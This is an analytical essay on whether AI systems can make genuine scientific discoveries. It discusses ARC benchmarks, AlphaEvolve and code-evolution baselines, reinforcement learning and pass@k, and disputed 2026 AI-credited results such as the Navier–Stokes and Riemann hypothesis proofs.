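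This is good evidence that learned patterns can lead to correct answers that were not in the training data, but the discoveries were small. The researchers chose the problem, supplied most of the constraints and knew the answer. They counted a set of sixteen attempts as a success if any one was right, while a chemist without an answer key would have to test all sixteen. The theorem also assumes that a frontier exists and doesn't explain how a model finds it.

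### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) claims that language models can't generate valid scientific data beyond a fixed boundary. A task lies beyond the boundary if it falls outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the model hasn't learned, or depends on information from after the model's training.

The evidence comes from one electrical circuit, a short circuit containing diodes. Kimuya and colleagues asked a language model to write programs that would generate data for it, once with only basic details and once with the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with real measurements. The generated voltages, currents and resistances were almost perfectly consistent with one another, with a typical mismatch of about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, compared with 0.006 ohms in the experiment. The program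 written from the full procedure also put all the data in the wrong voltage range.

An error of $5 \times 10^{-17}$ is about the size of a computer's rounding error, so the program probably calculated the resistance directly from the voltage and current. That makes the data unrealistic, but a person could write the same program. The model also had no access to the circuit, and a person without access couldn't have reported real measurements either. The wrong voltage range is a more serious mistake. Still, a test on one circuit can't support a claim about all language models and all new science.

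A larger problem is that models cross the Novelty Horizon all the time under this definition. Balestriero and colleagues found that almost every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, has a stronger argument for a similar conclusion. In his textbook Deep Learning with Python, he describes a language model as an "interpolative database" that retrieves and reapplies small programs it memorized in training. In his view, a model's success at a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity", so he expects models to fail on a sufficiently unfamiliar problem, however simple it is.

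One of Chollet's examples is the question of whether ten kilos of steel are heavier than one kilo of feathers. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, because that is the answer to the well-known trick question about one kilo of each. Developers fixed this and similar mistakes, but Chollet thinks they only patched individual cases. He contrasts this with how people landed rockets on the Moon. A network might need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas engineers could use physics to work out a solution and succeed within a few attempts.

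The ARC tests measure this kind of adaptation. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Zahavy considers this inference a form of abduction, because there are too few examples for statistics and no stated rule to apply. Chollet's textbook shows a simple puzzle that no leading model could solve at the time of writing. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

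ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. Scores on the main test set rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
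| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The March score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, and the later scores come from its result pages for the two newer models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what information the model keeps. The foundation considers the standard harness the fair basis for comparing models. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which is the text available to the model as it plays.

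The two September scores come from the same model on the same day, so training can't explain the 37-point difference between them. The most likely explanation is memory. A player who forgets which actions failed has to try them again, and one who forgets a rule can't use it in a plan. This suggests that Astra's success depends heavily on work done during the game, with support from outside the network.

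Training probably explains much of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Once the format was public, developers could build thousands of similar games and reward models for winning, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from practice games. A model could learn habits that help in almost any of these games, such as trying each control once and noting what changes. The published scores don't show how much of this training each model received.

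But training alone can't give a model the rules of a game it hasn't seen. The player has to discover them by acting, then choose moves that lead to a win. That fits this report's definition of search, even if learned habits guide most of the exploration. The gain therefore probably comes from both training and search, in unknown proportions. Researchers could measure each share by varying the practice games while keeping the harness fixed, and by limiting a trained model's reasoning and memory during play.

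Chollet's claim looks wrong if it applies to whole AI systems, unless training has made the new games familiar. But then "familiar" would include games whose rules the model has never seen, and his claim would limit AI much less. His narrower claim, that a network can't put together a new program without some kind of search, is compatible with the scores because Astra reasons and acts over many steps.

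Like Go and chess, these games are still much easier to practise than research, and their designers made sure each has a solution. Einstein spent two years on the wrong equations, and apart from Mercury's orbit he had few measurements that could show him how close he was.

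## Search outside the network

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example), argued in 2026 that discovery takes three steps. A system has to produce different options (variation), test them (evaluation), and keep the ones that work (selective retention). According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks a model trained only to imitate lacks evaluation. It may produce something new and valuable, but it can't recognize the value, so it doesn't keep it.

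Few leading AI systems are now of that kind, because developers also train them with rewards and let them run programs or check proofs. Sutton accepts this, and names the coding assistant Claude Code and the theorem prover AlphaProof among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery." He also lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is an awkward example because it relies mainly on learned patterns and doesn't test its predictions on real proteins.

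Sutton's claim about pure imitation is probably a little too strong. Human writing includes reviews, corrections and retracted proofs, so a model that imitates it learns to criticize ideas as well as propose them, though its criticism of new ideas may be unreliable. In any case, he allows the missing step to come from outside the network, and researchers have built systems that work this way.

### One turn of the loop

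In program evolution, a language model supplies the variation and a separate program does the evaluation. Google DeepMind built two well-known examples, FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. The system then repeats these steps:

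1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes a change to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, often on easy tests first so that bad candidates fail quickly.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, which supplies the next prompt.

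The database favours programs with high scores but keeps some variety, so that the system doesn't spend all its time polishing one idea.

Google used an early version to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve produced this rule for scoring a machine:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

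Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. A machine where the job would use half of each scores −3. One where it would use 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, so the scheduler ranks the first machine higher. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve did the searching beforehand, so the scheduler only applies a formula.

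AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, where fewer multiplications mean faster programs. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods and improved it through 15 successive changes, such as adding random noise and penalizing numbers that weren't close to whole or half numbers. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also works recursively on larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49.

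Many of the individual changes were familiar techniques in machine learning, so a model could plausibly have proposed them by recombining what it had learned. The combination gave a result that nobody had found in 56 years. The model didn't have to predict which changes would help, because the evaluator measured their effects.

### How much each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. They turned off evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. This worsened results on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Using only a small language model also worsened the matrix results. The results, reported as curves of a combined score averaged over three runs, show that evolution and the larger model both help, but not how much of the improvement comes from each.

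Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch suggests that a better model can replace some of the search. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and performs better with stronger models. However, AlphaEvolve has richer prompts and can change whole files instead of a single function, so the model doesn't explain the entire difference.

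Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that the evolutionary part of code-evolution systems often matters less than their designers assume. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Since AlphaEvolve isn't public, they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, as the evolutionary method. The simplest alternative sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best. Another generated programs in batches, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score.

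| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
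| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Of the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the batch method did so on six. Breeding from the best programs was therefore often unnecessary, although every method still needed a test to pick the best program. The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a few of these results may be due to luck. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the kissing number is another reason not to dismiss long searches, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

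*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a result more favourable to evolutionary search. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full evolutionary system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 such runs of 100 iterations each, using four evolutionary systems. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, even though structural changes were more likely to raise the score. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimizer. After only 24 evaluations each, 13 of them matched or beat their run's final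 best. So ordinary numerical tuning could often do the work of the later part of a run, once the model had produced a program worth tuning.

People also contribute a great deal. Search with the old formulation of the uncertainty inequality had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method improved the bound to 0.3482. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve and other tools on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. According to Gideoni and colleagues, that team found that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could determine whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

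Some of this expert knowledge can come from the literature. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that reads research papers between rounds of evolution. Its best score on a circle-packing task was 2.981, compared with 2.735 when it relied only on what the model had learned in training. In all these studies, people still chose the problem and decided what counted as a better answer. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. But external mathematicians had suggested most of the problems where it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

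### Search in written reasoning

A language model can carry out a similar loop in its own text. For example, to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each number once, it might write 8 + 8 + 7 = 23, then reject that start because adding or subtracting 4 gives 27 or 19. It might then try 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The text contains proposals, checks and backtracking, and each written step gives the model another forward pass.

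Reinforcement learning can make this kind of text more common without anyone writing examples of it. The model makes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its arithmetic, training will make checking more frequent.

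The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this on a model trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, with the same reinforcement learning on number puzzles like the one above. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved much more than Llama, which rarely did. Llama had lacked the habit of searching, and after it learned from a few examples of checking and backtracking, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

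### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use rare ones more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Before reinforcement learning, a model might solve each of ten test problems on 5% of attempts. Afterwards, it might solve six of them on 80% of attempts and never solve the other four.

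| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the original overtakes it at 18. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, the same models before that training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning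 mostly brings out reasoning that the base model could already produce.

A model can reach a correct answer without correct reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and usually found at least one valid solution. Programming tests are also much harder to pass by guessing, so luck doesn't explain the whole result.

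*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, reports the opposite for some tasks. The team trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. On some puzzles, the trained model did well where the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematical tests where it had been strong, pass@k at high k stayed the same or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, so it hadn't learned only from human text.

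*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) suggests that a model could gain new abilities by learning to combine ones it already has. The researchers taught a model several made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then handle combinations it hadn't practised, including longer ones. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

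The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in theory it already has nearly every ability. In practice, the number of attempts needed matters. If a base model finds a proof once in a million attempts, it needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Training that raises the rate to one in ten cuts that to about seven, which makes the proof practical to find whether or not we call the ability new. Yue and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution in research, because a model that has become very reliable on familiar problems may no longer produce the unusual approaches that a new problem needs.

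The correct attempt counted by pass@k is also useful only if somebody can recognize it. With a proof checker, a developer can run the base model 1,000 times and keep the valid proof. Without one, the developer may not be able to tell that proof from the 999 failures. Reinforcement learning does part of this search during training, using the checker, so that the model needs fewer attempts later.

### Where no cheap verifier exists

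A network that only interpolates can therefore be part of a system that searches well, provided that some of its proposals are good and a test can identify them with little effort. Much of mathematics and programming meets these conditions. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), similarly concludes that searching among a model's ideas broadens exploration, but that correctness depends on strong evaluation signals.

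Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses battery materials to show why such tasks are difficult. Calculating a material's properties from quantum mechanics takes hours and only roughly indicates whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and researchers must then interpret the result.

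A search can go wrong when it relies on a substitute that is easier to run than the real test, just as it can with a flawed simulator. Pelleriti and colleagues saw this with programming contests that have both public and hidden tests. On one problem, a system's public score improved while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same hidden tests.

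Random noise can mislead a search too. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design programs that call a language model repeatedly to answer AIME questions. The chosen programs scored more than ten percentage points lower on the final test than on the validation questions. The final test was probably harder, which would explain part of the drop, but selection alone can produce a drop this large. If 50 programs each have a true accuracy of 50% and get independent scores on 100 questions, the highest score will be about 61%.

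When tests are expensive, the quality of the proposals matters more. The pass@k formula gives a rough estimate of how much more, where k is the number of experiments a laboratory can run. If one proposal in 1,000 is good and the laboratory can test ten, its chance of success is about 1%. If the model can narrow the proposals so that one in ten is good, the chance rises to 65%. Reinforcement learning would be most useful for these tasks, but their rewards are also the hardest to collect.

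Some of this judgment can come from learned patterns. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on failed experiments, which papers usually omit, was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis of AI systems doing scientific tasks, in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. This fits the idea that an outer loop adds little when it has no strong test to apply, though the analysis didn't test this directly.

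Asking another language model to judge the proposals is inexpensive, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes. Bisht and colleagues asked twelve leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that their answers converged. They suspect that training on human preferences makes models favour the consensus. A judge with this bias would be least reliable on discoveries that contradict accepted theory. When Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry in 1982, crystallographers thought no crystal could produce one. He kept the result, and explaining it took further experiments and a new idea of what a crystal could be.

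## Discoveries credited to AI in mathematics and biology

Between May and November 2026, AI companies announced several discoveries that would have made a human researcher famous. The table compares four of them. Here, an agent is a copy of a language model that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

| Discovery (2026) | Who posed the problem | Work on it | What checked the answer | Closest other work |
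|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, disproved in May | Paul Erdős, 1946 | Over 75,000 words of reasoning, even in a shortened version | Nine outside mathematicians | Known tools from number theory that nobody had used this way |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Lean | A related result by two mathematicians working with AI |
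| Viral enzyme system, September | Anthropic's biologists | 950 agents for 21 hours | Laboratory tests, which haven't shown what it does | A Copenhagen researcher claims the same finding |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | One mathematician and Claude, about six weeks | Lean and other proof checkers | A separate, unfinished human proof |

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of $n$ points in the plane, and how fast this maximum grows with $n$. Five points, for example, form ten pairs, and at most seven of them can be one unit apart. Suitable square grids give a count that grows slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the maximum stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough.

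An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin estimates that these arrangements gain roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. If that means 1% more pairs per point, the count grows like $n^{1.014}$, and it takes about 70 doublings to get twice as many pairs per point. The gain is tiny, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed gain. The full problem is still open, because the best known upper limit, from 1984, grows like $n^{4/3}$, which would allow a gain of 26% per doubling.

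The points of a square grid correspond to the complex numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers, and mathematicians know many richer number systems of this kind. To improve on Erdős's bound, the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. Sawin says the more obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of a single system, only gives the old bound again.

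Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, said that to find this disproof, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think of translating the grid into other number systems, and know class field theory, a specialized part of number theory. A model can acquire the knowledge in training and use long written reasoning in place of the time a person would spend. Nan Boyi (南博一, 2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* that the model tried many directions that looked absurd. Bloom thinks it succeeded because it kept exploring where people would have given up, though he stresses that people were also involved.

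The model searched through written reasoning, using tools it had learned. Sendhil Mullainathan, who considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, told *Nature* that the model didn't use simple brute force. Zhang reports that he thinks it introduced some small new abstractions but still brought together ideas from the existing literature. SoylentNews (2026), reposting an *Ars Technica* article, finds no genuinely new technique in the proof. These judgements differ mainly over how new an abstraction must be to count.

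The nine mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, and others have since extended it. Hulick (2026) also reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct.

Earlier claims about Erdős's problems were much weaker. In late 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved problem 124, open for nearly 30 years, without help. Bloom replied that the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data, according to *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), an article in the Taiwanese science magazine 科學人. Aristotle had also solved only a weaker version of the problem. These objections don't work well against the unit distance result. Bloom had put that conjecture on his list of the ten best Erdős problems a month before the model disproved it, and it was assumed to be true in most of the literature.

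### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion, which makes this hard to achieve. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, accepts either a proof that smooth flows stay smooth (versions A and B) or an example of a breakdown (versions C and D).

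OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found a breakdown:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other hard problems.
2. It gave versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity), in about 50 hours.
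4. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used its coding model Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
6. One group found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while it spins faster and faster. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

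This is search outside the network on a very large scale. The work on Navier–Stokes alone produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read nonstop. The agents proposed and developed ideas, but people chose the problems, decided when to abandon most of them, and arranged for groups to share the best ideas.

The problem was also ready to be solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem solved, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing breakdowns driven by outside forces that weren't smooth. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, built on that work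 with the help of several language models to obtain a breakdown with a smooth force for the Euler equations.

Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI learned of their work and raced to beat them. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If such data did help, the agents had less to work out for themselves. Outsiders can't measure how much it helped without access to the training data.

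A team that hears even just an accurate rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem learns that the problem is worth spending a lot of money on that week, which nobody knew for the previous 90 years.

By late September, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes their confidence to the Lean check. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the 166-page manuscript needed serious rewriting before it could help the field. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that at a forum in Heidelberg that month, Michael Harris of Columbia University called the companies' behaviour predatory, while Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who had joined OpenAI in July, complained that the dispute was overshadowing the main news. Alpöge and Buckmaster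 announced a stronger solution to the problem in November.

### The October manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. People need to check those results, and the few dozen specialists in each field can't quickly read hundreds of papers.

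A month later Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

extended to complex numbers $s$ where the sum itself has no finite value. Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at points with real part ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from mathematicians' estimates.

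Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the work towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand the whole proof. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

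Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned that a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis and found that the two matched, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

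Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a week a team at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version and found no errors. He is also writing an account of the ideas for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by late November. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

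The proof is almost certainly correct, but until somebody understands it, we can't say what kind of advance it is. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof probably needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A new type of mathematics would be strong evidence against mere recombination of existing ideas, while a new connection would make the proof more like the unit distance disproof.

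Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, also released an incomplete draft of a possible human proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, finds it credible and says its approach is completely different. Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If it holds up, one person could prove the hypothesis unaided, and AI's main advantage was speed.

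### An enzyme system and five drugs

Anthropic's biologists gave Claude a much vaguer task: to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News reports that Claude agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and reported it to the scientists. The pattern occurs in viruses that attack bacteria and resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method.

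No program can test whether an enzyme is interesting in the way a proof checker can test a mathematical proof. The agents had to judge this from what they had learned, probably including what biologists have found interesting before. They therefore combined an exhaustive search of the candidates with learned judgment about which ones mattered. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes this as looking for a needle in a haystack rather than making an imaginative breakthrough. He also notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

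The finding is preliminary. As of October, Anthropic's scientists didn't know what the system does and hadn't published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) explains that the agents found a pattern around known enzymes, not a new sequence, and quotes a biologist who says finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Narrowing down candidates is still valuable, since Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

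Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking them deliberately and can't show that it did. He thinks it is more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested.

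How much the agents' search contributed depends on which explanation is right. If Mestre's drafts somehow reached the training data, the agents may only have recognized a pattern they had already learned. If Anthropic's biologists knew roughly where to look, they had already done much of the search themselves. If neither is true, two groups found the same thing independently, as often happens in science, and the agents' search deserves the credit.

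Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin also propose hypotheses in biology for people to test. *Nature* published studies of both in 2026. The evidence includes laboratory tests of five drugs, which are more informative than expert opinion of a hypothesis. However, the evidence lacks a comparison with specialist methods for finding drugs. If existing software would have ranked the same drugs highly, the tests show that the drugs were sensible choices but not that a language model's reasoning added anything.

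### Science that needs new words

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins raises an objection that would apply even if all these results were confirmed. He argues that human intelligence belongs to groups more than to individual brains. Nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, for example, and no single speaker controls how the language changes. Scientists at a frontier likewise have to agree on what to look for, what counts as a result and what to call it, and in his view a system outside their community can't take part in that.

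Supporters of BACON, a program from the 1980s, credited it with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins says it only found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. Kepler had to work from raw observations and separate the data from the noise.

Collins accepts that computers can make new discoveries in what he calls a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data. He includes mathematical problems and molecular biology in this category. He calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science because its researchers agree about the basic entities and mostly lack the resources to explore them all. The enzyme search fits this description well.

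That concession makes the objection much weaker here. A new drug or a better battery material could change the world without requiring any new scientific vocabulary. A system limited to hypernormal science could therefore do transformative tasks, though it might not produce a new theory comparable to quantum mechanics. Some discoveries, such as Shechtman's crystal, do need new language.

Collins's claim that AI can't join in this work is harder to defend. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, and a group like that could coin terms for its own use, though human scientists might not adopt them. Mathematicians have struggled to learn anything from the proof, so Collins is right that a correct result doesn't automatically become part of a community's knowledge.

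RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) made a related distinction between computational discoveries and conceptual ones, which are ideas that make people say "I get it now" and let them build on what they've understood. It predicted that AI's contribution would remain ambiguous for several years, but expressed the hope that this was wrong. It was right that people would argue about the credit, but too cautious about how soon an AI system would produce something far beyond its user's own ability, which is how Alpöge describes the end of his work with Claude.

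### Why successes don't reveal the method

When companies announce their successes, it is hard to tell how capable their systems are without knowing how many problems they tried. Suppose one company's model attempts 1,000 open problems with a 1% chance of solving each, and another's attempts 100 with a 10% chance. Both companies can expect to announce about ten solutions. The weaker model might succeed only on problems that happen to be very similar to solved ones, but its list of solutions could look just as impressive.

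Failures sometimes become public because of a related success. In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed but produced a new result about the zeta function, and without that result the company would have had little reason to write about it. In September, OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one. This isn't a fair measure of their success rate, because the company took agents off the other problems before they had finished.

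A fixed list of problems is a better measure of what a model can do reliably than announced solutions, because it also counts the failures. FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organization Epoch AI, is a set of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (about 3%) on the fixed budget and reportedly 5 (about 7%) over all attempts. The gain from further attempts suggests that repeated sampling helps, though the numbers are very small.

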